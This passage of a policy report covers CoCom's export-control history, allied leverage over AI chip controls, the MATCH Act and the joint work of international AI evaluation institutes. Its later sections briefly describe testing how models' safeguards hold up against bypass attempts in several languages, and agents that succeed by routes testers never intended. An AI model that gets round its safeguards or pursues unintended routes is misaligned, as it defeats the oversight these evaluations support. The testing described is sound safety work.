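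Adding or removing a product required unanimity, so a single member's objection could keep a product off the list, leaving everyone free to sell it, or keep it on the list, so that everyone had to go on restricting it. Since the United States usually wanted the longest list, it benefited most from the rule on removals. A National Academies panel wanted to drop unanimity for removals because governments that no longer believed in a control might enforce it laxly (*An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, 1987).

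The United States also restricted many goods on its own. In 1984 its list was a third longer than CoCom's, according to *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*. Acting alone could cost American companies sales. In 1978 President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, and the contract eventually went to a French company.

### How one application reached an answer

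Around 1970, International Computers Limited (ICL), a British company, wanted to sell two of its 1906A computers to a physics institute at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, for over £5 million. An exporter first applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception to the embargo, which required the agreement of all the members. Delegates met every week in Paris to consider such requests, after officials in each capital had studied the product, the buyer, the intended use, and whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.

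The United States objected to ICL's sale of computers to the Soviet Union, so the prime minister, Edward Heath, raised it with President Nixon in December 1970. In March 1971, MPs asked whether Nixon wanted Britain to insist on inspecting the computers there, but Heath would not disclose the discussions (Hansard, 1971). Nixon wrote in May that an arrangement "should be possible", and the United States lifted the restriction on 25 June, according to US State Department records. A week later, Heath told Parliament that the contract would include conditions to ensure the computers were used only for peaceful purposes (Hansard).

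Few cases reached a president. The committee was supposed to decide within 18 days, with an automatic two-week extension and further weekly extensions if the requesting government allowed them. The United States missed these deadlines most often. It sent each request to several departments, which could appeal disagreements to more senior officials twice. Congressional auditors found that some of its export officials did not know about the deadlines.

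OTA's figures for 1974 to 1977 show what happened to the requests:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

In practice, the veto mostly let the United States block its allies' sales. The members refused about 2 per cent of requests over the four years. American exporters made roughly two-fifths of the requests, but the study's case counts show no refusals of American requests. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed in 1977.

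The low refusal rate understates the veto's effect. Governments kept some difficult cases away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history of Britain's experience with export controls, describes the United States as typically trying to deny exemptions. Sales could still be approved after a US objection, as in the ICL case, where the sale went ahead once the exporter accepted conditions.

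A government could also defy a refusal by declaring that its national interest required the sale. A State Department official told OTA that members had done this about twelve times in thirty years. The veto therefore had no legal force, but governments nearly always respected it.

The figures come from a period of relaxed relations with Moscow. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded the other members to stop granting Moscow exceptions for goods under the general embargo.

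### Britain's break over China

During the Korean War, the allies restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. Diplomats called the gap the "China differential", and a separate China Committee managed it. Britain wanted to end the differential. In January 1957 the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the Commons that Britain could relax the controls only in consultation with its allies, though the exceptions procedure "gives us some latitude" (Hansard, 1957).

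The China Committee held three weeks of talks that May. On 30 May Lloyd announced that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc (Hansard). Within days, the government said it would license the sale to China of any goods that exporters could send to the Soviet bloc without a licence (Hansard). The stricter controls on China ended that year, and the China Committee stopped operating separately.

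Britain announced the change and kept its controls on the Soviet bloc, so it was not cheating. But it showed that a member could openly abandon a rule the United States wanted to keep and still remain in CoCom.

By then the United States had lost much of its economic leverage. In 1949, American aid to Western Europe was more than three times as large as the region's trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade exceeded the aid. The Battle Act of 1951 allowed the United States to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to communist states, but no president ever did. The United States sometimes agreed to exceptions in CoCom partly because they gave the president grounds for continuing aid.

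In 1958 Britain proposed deep cuts to the main list. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, recalled the bitterness over China and argued for a more liberal policy than the one other officials had drafted. The members cut the list from 181 items in March to 118 in July.

Exceptions also gave partners a reason to stay in the agreement. The historian Frank Cain describes in *Computers and the Cold War* how the United States kept Britain engaged with CoCom by letting it sell slower computers to the East while strictly controlling sales of faster ones.

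### The Siberian gas pipeline

American governments sometimes went around the committee when they expected it to refuse. In 1962 the United States wanted to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It knew Britain would not agree in CoCom, so it went through NATO instead. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain ignored the NATO decision, and the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year.

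Twenty years later the dispute was over a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made such equipment under American licences. European manufacturers had already signed contracts, and some of their turbines used General Electric technology. Like today's foreign direct product rule, the ban covered goods made outside the United States.

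Britain, France, Italy and West Germany refused to comply with the American ban. The British government used a law against foreign interference in trade to stop companies from obeying it, and France ordered the French subsidiary of an American firm, Dresser, to deliver its compressors. Washington penalised companies that shipped equipment, but Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982 and announced that the allies had agreed to study a common policy on trade with the Soviet bloc.

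In *Economic Containment*, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno distinguishes a strategic embargo, which covers goods of military value, from economic warfare, which aims to weaken an adversary's whole economy. He treats the pipeline dispute as a revival of economic warfare that the allies rejected. This distinction explains why the dispute did not destroy CoCom. In January 1982 its members held their first ministerial meeting in 25 years, and by 1985 they had added robotics, software and semiconductor manufacturing equipment to the controls. While they were resisting American orders about gas, the allies accepted new restrictions on chipmaking because they could see the military purpose and had a vote on the control list.

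### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sales

CoCom relied on each government to police its own companies. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union eight milling machines that could shape ship propellers, and the Norwegian arms company Kongsberg supplied computer controls for them. The machines were under embargo, but the companies falsely described them to their governments as simpler equipment. US officials believed the machines helped the Soviet navy make its submarines quieter, though experts disagreed about how much.

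A Japanese trading-company employee reported the sales to CoCom in 1985. Japan's first inquiry accepted Toshiba Machine's denial, and the affair became public only in 1987. CoCom had no inspectors of its own, so a company that deceived its government also deceived the other members.

Congress responded by restricting imports from the companies responsible, and Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports. American pressure met far less resistance than in 1982, when Reagan tried to impose a rule that the European governments opposed. Toshiba Machine, by contrast, had broken a rule that Japan had accepted.

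Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that the disclosure had set back Americans who wanted looser export controls. But in January 1988 the members agreed to drop controls on some items, including some less advanced computers, and to spend more on policing the rest (Lachica and Browning, *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*, 1988).

### Wassenaar and the controls outside it

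The embargo lost most of its purpose as the Soviet threat receded. In May 1991 the allies agreed to halve the list of restricted high-technology products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ease High-Tech Ban Against Soviets*. They began negotiating a successor in November 1993, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and dissolved CoCom in March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement started in 1996 with 33 founding states (Molnár, 2026, *General Debate Statement*), including Russia.

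Wassenaar's members agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods, so any member can veto a change to the lists. But each member decides alone whether to license a sale. The allies therefore share less of the decision than they did when they could veto one another's exports.

Russia has used that veto to block several additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members and holds one plenary meeting a year. Russia would not vote for its own expulsion, according to an analysis summarised by WorldECR (2024). Even so, members have not abandoned the arrangement, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found that it and the other export control groups still made small updates to their lists in 2025.

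Like-minded states get around Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement by adopting the blocked controls in their own law. They can start from technical definitions that members have already discussed, so they do not need to negotiate each one from scratch. Matching American controls also gives them easier access to some American technology. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department created a licence exception for exports of certain emerging technologies to countries with equivalent controls, according to an analysis on the website of CFISS, a research organisation.

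In May 2024, EU ministers committed to work on bringing controls that Russia had blocked in the Wassenaar Arrangement into EU law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). In September 2025, the European Commission added quantum technology, equipment for making and testing chips, and advanced computing circuits to the EU's control list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). National authorities still decide on licences. The Netherlands and Japan had already restricted exports of chipmaking equipment outside Wassenaar.

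Governments can adopt matching controls faster than a committee of 42 can agree on them, but these controls do not replace the CoCom veto. Each government still licenses exports alone, so smaller allies no longer have the formal power to block an American sale, though they hardly ever used it in CoCom.

### Whether CoCom's conditions hold for AI

*Study of the COCOM System* (Johnson 1973) reports that the American agencies all considered CoCom effective, although they worried about keeping the allies' cooperation. These agencies helped to run the system they were judging. When OTA asked European and Japanese officials whether things would be different without CoCom, the general answer was "yes, but not much". The evidence that allies could operate a joint veto for decades is stronger than the evidence that the veto greatly slowed the Soviet military.

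The allies could operate a joint veto partly because they agreed on the threat. The National Academies panel found that no ally seriously disputed the military danger of Soviet purchases of advanced Western technology. The allies agreed less about China in 1957, and the special controls on China did not last. They disagree about China today as well, so a joint veto on AI exports would start with less agreement than CoCom's members had about the Soviet Union.

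CoCom also had few members, and most of them made products that could replace American ones. Allies still make substitutes for some American chips and chipmaking machines, but not for frontier models. The United States can withhold its frontier models from China without allied help, so it has little reason to give its allies a veto over their export.

Access to American technology was an important reward for cooperation. French companies, for example, needed American licences to re-export products that contained American technology. Allies now want American chips and models at least as much, and easier licensing could again reward them for accepting common controls. But this incentive is weaker if Washington might suddenly withdraw access, as it did in June 2026.

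The members lost little trade compared with what allies would lose now. Communist countries had few exports to pay for Western technology, and they accounted for only a small share of Japan's trade. China is one of the world's largest markets for chips and the machines that make them. If an allied government accepted a veto, its leading technology companies could lose sales they depend on, and they would press the government to use any exception the rules allowed.

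CoCom's review schedule would also be slow for AI. Its members reviewed their lists every three or four years, and the National Academies panel had already suggested every two. An AI model can be out of date within months. Members also told OTA that they lacked the legal authority to control know-how, as opposed to equipment. Model weights, which a company can send abroad as a file, would be hard to control for similar reasons. A joint veto therefore looks most feasible for a short list of chips and chipmaking machines, as long as the United States compensates the allies whose companies lose sales.

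## Whether allies have bargaining power over AI chips

No ally can block an American sale of AI chips today, as Britain or Japan formally could under CoCom. But several allies host companies that the American chip industry could not replace for years, and China can get around American controls unless those companies restrict their sales too. Allied governments have used this position to influence the rules for their own companies, but it has given them no say over American ones.

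### Which companies are hard to replace

An AI chip begins as a design, usually Nvidia's, made with American software. A factory uses light to print the design onto a silicon wafer, a step called lithography, and etches and coats the wafer layer by layer. A packaging plant then joins the finished processor to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data.

| Step | Main companies in allied countries and Taiwan | Main American companies |
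|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | Arm (Britain) | Nvidia, AMD, Synopsys, Cadence |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | None |
| Etching, coating and other tools | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA |
| Wafers and chemicals | Shin-Etsu and other Japanese companies | None of similar size |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Micron |
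| Manufacture of advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung | Intel |

ASML has the strongest position. It is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors, and the two South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, but each has at least one competitor.

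Lithography is also where China is furthest behind. Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1 per cent of the country's needs, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Across all chipmaking tools, the broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese companies now make more than 25 per cent of sales in their home market, up from less than 10 per cent in 2021, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026).

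An ally could refuse to restrict its sales to China, or it could threaten to withhold supplies from the United States. Refusing is easier, because withholding supplies invites retaliation. If the Dutch government blocked sales of EUV machines to Intel, it could expect the United States to block sales of American parts to ASML, which makes the machines' light sources in California. South Korea and Taiwan have strong companies but less freedom to use them as leverage, because both rely on the United States for their defence. Samsung and SK Hynix also need American permission to import equipment for their large memory factories in China.

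### How the controls reached the allies

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government first stopped ASML from selling an EUV machine to China in 2019, at the last minute and under heavy American pressure. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, says the machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale by law, so Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, took the matter to the Dutch prime minister. It adds that American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. If this account is right, the United States needed Dutch consent to stop the sale.

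On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, acting alone, required licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips and some machines for making them. It also restricted the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories. The rules applied to American toolmakers at once, but Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China many comparable machines.

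In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished understanding on chipmaking equipment. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its export control list that July. In September the Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's most advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet (EUV). Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rules, and each kept its own licensing office.

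Chinese factories then bought the machines that were still available. They accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. By one estimate, they have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses such machines to make Huawei's AI processors, although industry insiders think only about 40 per cent of the chips work, compared with the usual 80 per cent.

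Washington responded by requiring American licences for sales to China of two older ASML machines, the 1970i and the 1980i. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own controls to both, and ASML told shareholders that The Hague would take over the licensing, according to Amuse on X. The Dutch regained the right to decide on each application by adopting a restriction Washington had already imposed, so sales to Chinese buyers still needed a licence.

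The United States turned this exchange into a general rule in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American licensing requirements to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and Britain. Any other country could get an exemption by adding the same equipment to its own export control list and reviewing licence applications under the same policy.

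South Korea and Taiwan were not among the 33 exempted countries. The bureau explained that the listed governments belonged to international export-control regimes and had the legal authority to control the equipment. South Korea belongs to one such regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement, so membership alone cannot have been enough. The same rule restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, and the bureau offered no country a similar exemption from that restriction, although South Korean companies are the main suppliers.

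### How American law reaches a machine made abroad

The foreign direct product rule is a set of rules for different goods and buyers. The one the bureau added for chip equipment in December 2024 works as follows for a hypothetical South Korean company selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory.

1. The company checks whether the bureau lists that type of machine. Suppose it does, because the machine helps to make advanced chips.
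2. It considers the destination. The rule applies if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the machine is going to China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo.
3. It looks for a link to American technology. The machine contains a small control chip from a factory in Taiwan, and that factory uses equipment built with American technology. This link is enough, even if every other part is South Korean.
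4. It looks for an exemption. South Korea is not one of the 33 countries, so the company is exempt only if South Korea has equivalent controls.
5. If there is no exemption, it must ask Washington for a licence.

The third step covers almost everything, because the bureau found American-derived tools to be so common in chip factories that it treats even one chip in a listed machine as a warning that the rule applies. The exporter must then investigate before going ahead. A separate provision covers machines that contain American-made chips, however small their share of the machine's value.

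A Dutch company with no Chinese parent would need no American licence under this rule to sell the same machine, though it would need a Dutch licence if the machine were on the Dutch or European list. The exemption matters a great deal to allied companies, but it is part of an American regulation, which the bureau can amend without their governments' agreement.

Foreign companies obey American export controls because the United States can fine them or cut off their supply of American parts and software. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, Britain and France told companies to defy a similar American order. The Netherlands and Japan have instead written their own controls, which left more licensing decisions to their own governments.

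### Decisions Washington made alone

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted nearly every country into three groups by its access to AI chips. Eighteen allies and partners, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, would have had almost unrestricted access, and countries under an American arms embargo would have had none. All other countries would have faced a national cap on computing power. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), this middle group included Israel and Poland.

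Poland's ranking shows that a formal alliance counted for little. Poland belongs to NATO and the EU, but the rule put it and 16 other EU members in the middle group, below neighboring Germany. A company from that group with special approval could have obtained more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed to its whole country, so the rule also gave companies a reason to satisfy Washington directly.

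The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule. The administration never enforced the rule, and the bureau formally removed it only in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The countries in the middle group avoided their caps because a new administration disliked the policy.

Washington also reversed its 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 sales to China, then allowed case-by-case sales of the more powerful H200 in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. By early December 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The company still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Critics in the Netherlands complain that American companies keep getting exemptions while Washington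 asks ASML to give up sales for the sake of security.

Allies can also be harmed by an American rule that Washington later gives up in negotiations. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. CSIS says American pressure connected with this rule contributed to the Dutch government's decision to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China retaliated against Nexperia, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda factories in Mexico. In November the United States suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 as a result of its trade talks with China, according to *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025).

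The latest rule concerns rented computing power. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips have been able to use them in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the bureau released a rule to stop this, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

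The rule applies worldwide. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that it may affect data centres in allied countries that already serve Chinese customers. Operators have 90 days to obtain a licence for such work. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips installed earlier if an operator later rents them to a restricted company.

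On 15 November, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration under Pax Silica, which recognises the importance of access to technology. The US rule published the next day required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and to most buyers in the Emirates. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli chip designers cannot obtain one of the approvals open to designers in many other partner countries, so those without an existing approval face immediate disruption. Companies headquartered in the US can still ship to their own facilities in Singapore without a licence if they meet reporting requirements.

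Singapore can improve its companies' chances by tightening its own controls. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, American officials will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with the US on enforcement. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but it began this consultation only after the rule took effect.

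### The MATCH Act

Since April 2026, Congress has been considering the MATCH Act, which would give allies a deadline for adopting American controls on chip equipment. Its backers cite China's purchases of DUV machines as proof that voluntary coordination is too slow. The bill would cover most of the DUV machines that ASML can still sell to China.

The committee text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would have American agencies identify essential equipment for which China has no comparable supplier, then ask allied governments to restrict it. After 240 days, the agencies would have to certify to Congress that all the allies had complied, or name those that had not. The Commerce Department would then have to extend American licensing to machines from the named countries, either directly or through the machines' American components.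 It could postpone the deadline once, by up to 60 days.

An ally that complied later could regain control of its own licensing. If Washington concluded that the ally had then weakened its rules, it would have to restore the American ones within 60 days. The ally would therefore administer licensing but could not choose a more lenient policy.

The U.S. Senate version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) set a shorter deadline of 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, but gave more weight to diplomacy. The agencies would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomatic channels before imposing controls. The bill also described an agreement supported by "positive incentives" as the best way to align policies, but did not specify what an ally would receive. It exempted existing factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies, which would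 protect Samsung and SK Hynix.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, but the final text had not appeared. Earlier versions would have ended the servicing of restricted machines in Chinese factories, but a change that helped equipment makers would let them continue with American permission. ASML's finance chief had warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to IO+.

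This change is hard to attribute to allied governments, because American toolmakers also wanted to keep their Chinese customers. Applied Materials earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does.

The Dutch government calls the bill's reach over foreign machines "unacceptable" and prefers to judge each sale separately. It also fears the bill would lead China to speed up its own toolmaking. According to CSIS, the bureau has lost many of its experienced negotiators and cut back contact with foreign governments, so it may struggle to reach the agreements that would spare allies from American controls.

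### Why the EU cannot easily act as one

EU law contains a common list of goods that need an export licence, but national authorities decide whether to grant each licence. A government may also control additional goods for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did with ASML's machines in 2023. Other members can choose to require licences based on the Dutch list.

The Netherlands and Japan can control equipment that is not on the Wassenaar list, although CSIS claims they cannot. Both countries' 2023 rules restricted machines that the Wassenaar members had not agreed to control. In its December 2024 rule, the United States also counted both governments among those with the necessary authority. The obstacle to a common EU position is that members have different industries to protect and different relations with Washington and Beijing.

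The division of powers between the EU and its member states weakens Europe's bargaining position. The Dutch government decides whether to license ASML's exports, but trade policy belongs to the EU, so it is the European Commission that can propose tariffs on American goods. Neither can, by itself, combine an offer of stricter licensing with a threat of tariffs. The United States can therefore negotiate with the Dutch government separately from the rest of the EU, and China can single out the Netherlands for punishment.

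Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarised a Politico report. Germany has its own stake because its companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential parts. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination with Washington. The ministers did not threaten retaliation.

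### Whether allies bargained or complied

These events fit two explanations. One is that allies bargained with the United States, accepting restrictions on China in return for control over how those restrictions applied to their own companies. The other is that allies complied because the United States could restrict their companies anyway, and then described the result as cooperation.

The case that allies had bargaining power is strongest before 2024. Washington apparently had no legal means to stop the 2019 EUV sale, and after issuing its own rules in October 2022, it spent months seeking agreement from allies. The Dutch and Japanese controls came later than the American ones and left China free to buy and maintain many machines. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. The MATCH Act also suggests that allies were not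 simply complying, since Congress would have little reason to compel allies that were already doing everything it wanted.

The evidence that allies comply with American policy has grown stronger since then. The Dutch took over licensing for the two older machines only after Washington had restricted them, and countries outside the list of 33 can get an exemption only by copying American policy. Each major change since 2019 has tightened the rules for allied toolmakers. The United States loosened its own restrictions on chip sales to China without needing anyone's consent.

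Delay alone does not settle the question, because a government that has already decided to obey may still stall for as long as possible. Records of Dutch licensing decisions would be better evidence. Taking over the licensing gave The Hague real authority if it has approved sales of the 1970i and 1980i that Washington would have refused, but mostly the appearance of sovereignty if it has refused them all. The unpublished 2023 understanding would also help, because it might show whether Washington gave anything in return.

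On the available evidence, allies bargained over when the controls would start, which machines they would cover and who would issue the licences. They bargained under a growing threat, and they have not persuaded Washington to drop a restriction it was determined to have. The arrangement reaches the third step of the ladder (common standards with national decisions) only for some equipment, and the United States largely sets the standards.

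No ally has tried the stronger form of leverage, withholding machines or memory from American companies. The Netherlands could not do this safely unless Japan, South Korea and Germany joined it or at least promised not to fill the gap, and all of them would have to accept the risk of American retaliation. The MATCH Act might give them a reason to discuss it, because an ally that expects to lose its licensing authority anyway has less to lose by resisting.

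## Whether allied institutes can test frontier models together

Allies have less influence over frontier models than over AI chips, but several of them employ people who know how to test a model.

Allied institutes can share test methods, results, or decisions about what a developer must do in response. Suppose the Japanese and Australian institutes both want to know whether a model can break into a company's network. If they share methods, they use the same simulated network and scoring. If they share results, the Japanese institute tells the Australian one that the model got in three times out of ten. If they share the decision, the two governments use an agreed rule to decide whether three in ten is too many. Allied institutes have made the most progress on sharing methods and none on sharing decisions.

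### The evaluation network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 and has had the same ten members since: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a move from institutional safety frameworks to rigorous, comparable assessments of AI. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. The new purpose probably made it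 easier for the Trump administration to stay, since agreeing on how to measure a model does not oblige anyone to restrict it.

The network depends on what its members choose to contribute. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggested joint funding, which could pay for a secretariat and help members with few resources take part.

### What the joint tests found

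American, British and Singaporean experts ran the first joint exercise in time for the network's opening meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released, on general academic knowledge, tasks in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in how the institutes ran a test or adjusted the model to perform well could change the result.

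The number of attempts a test allows can greatly change a model's score. In a hypothetical case, two institutes give a model the same 100 hacking problems, and the model has a one-in-five chance of solving each one on any attempt. The institute that allows one attempt per problem would record about 20 successes. The institute that allows ten, and counts a problem as solved if any attempt works, would record about 89, because the chance of failing ten independent attempts is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent. Both results would be correct, but a minister who saw only the totals might think the institutes had tested different models.

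Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025, and every member except the United States took part. The institutes tested two models whose weights anyone could download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with violent crime, other crimes, invasions of privacy or infringement of intellectual property, and others were attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. An AI model graded the answers, and people checked its grading.

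The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the pattern varied with the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied. The participants concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to local culture and that human reviewers need clearer instructions. This exercise is the best evidence that institutes gain from working together, because few of them could have judged answers in both Telugu and Kiswahili on their own.

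The same nine members carried out a third exercise in July 2025, on AI agents, which use software tools to complete multi-step tasks. Singapore led the tests of whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The tests used open and closed models and tasks from public benchmarks. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on how the models compared. An agent can fail because one of its tools breaks, or succeed by a route the testers never intended, so evaluators have to read its steps as well as its final answer.

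The network has not announced a joint test of an unreleased frontier model, although Britain and the United States have tested such models together. Testing a model that anyone can download is much easier for nine governments than persuading a developer to give them all early access to its newest one.

### The best-practice document of July 2026

Early in 2026 the members published a list of practices they agreed on and questions they had not settled. In July, when they met in Seoul, they completed a fuller guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for companies and other outside bodies that test models. (NAAIMES is the network's abbreviation.)

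The guide tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, and to check that the test measures it. They should score all answers the same way, but may vary the prompts between models to find the most each can do. They should also compare automated grades with human judgements on a sample, and record every change to a test. These rules would prevent much of the confusion that the first exercise uncovered.

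However, the guide covers only existing automated tests, mostly of a model's capabilities. It leaves out how to interpret results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, most questions specific to agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful more than an internet search would. A government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release would need most of what the guide omits. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

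The guide builds on an American one, NIST AI 800-2. Several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. The two countries with the most experience therefore supply most of the common method, which is sensible, but everyone who uses it may repeat their mistakes.

Members also published their own papers. In one, the French institute advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. The network would find this advice hard to apply because its members have no common decision to inform.

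### What Britain shares with Australia, Canada and Norway

Britain has supplemented the network with bilateral agreements, including a memorandum that ministers signed with Australia in Canberra on 25 May 2026. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two institutes will share information on what frontier models can do, work together on good testing practice and exchange research findings. The agreement also allows staff exchanges. It does not mention joint testing of any particular model.

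The agreement with Canada, announced on 13 October, renews a 2024 partnership and goes further on secrecy. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two governments to using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, already have procedures for handling one another's secrets. Britain and Canada will also work on compatible standards so that each can recognise the other's security practices. On joint testing, they promise only to explore "coordinated evaluation activities".

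Britain reached a further agreement with Norway in November.

The Five Eyes channel solves a problem for Canada, and it could do the same for Australia. It is less useful to Japan, South Korea, France and the European Commission, which are in the evaluation network but outside the Five Eyes. If the most useful results are shared through intelligence channels, some members of the network will know more than others about the same model.

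### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought governments, AI companies and researchers together to agree a declaration on AI safety. Its main promise on testing is a "common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". The framework would include common technical standards and tools, and focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. The signatories think existing networks, including the evaluation network, can help make methods and results easier to compare.

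They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. According to the text released by the Prime Minister of Canada, the repository could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. This would help a government that has no access to unreleased models, though others may consider the findings it most needs too sensitive to publish.

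ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that participants also committed to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. They will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build in ways to shut the models down.

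Reports differ on who signed. The Canadian government listed six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society groups or their representatives. Global News named Japan among the first governments to endorse the text. According to ABC Color, the French presidency listed leaders from Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone among the participants. Global News may have treated Japan's attendance as an endorsement, or Japan may have joined after Canada drew up its list, which was still "being updated". The French presidency also counted seven companies at the meeting, but others could have signed without attending.

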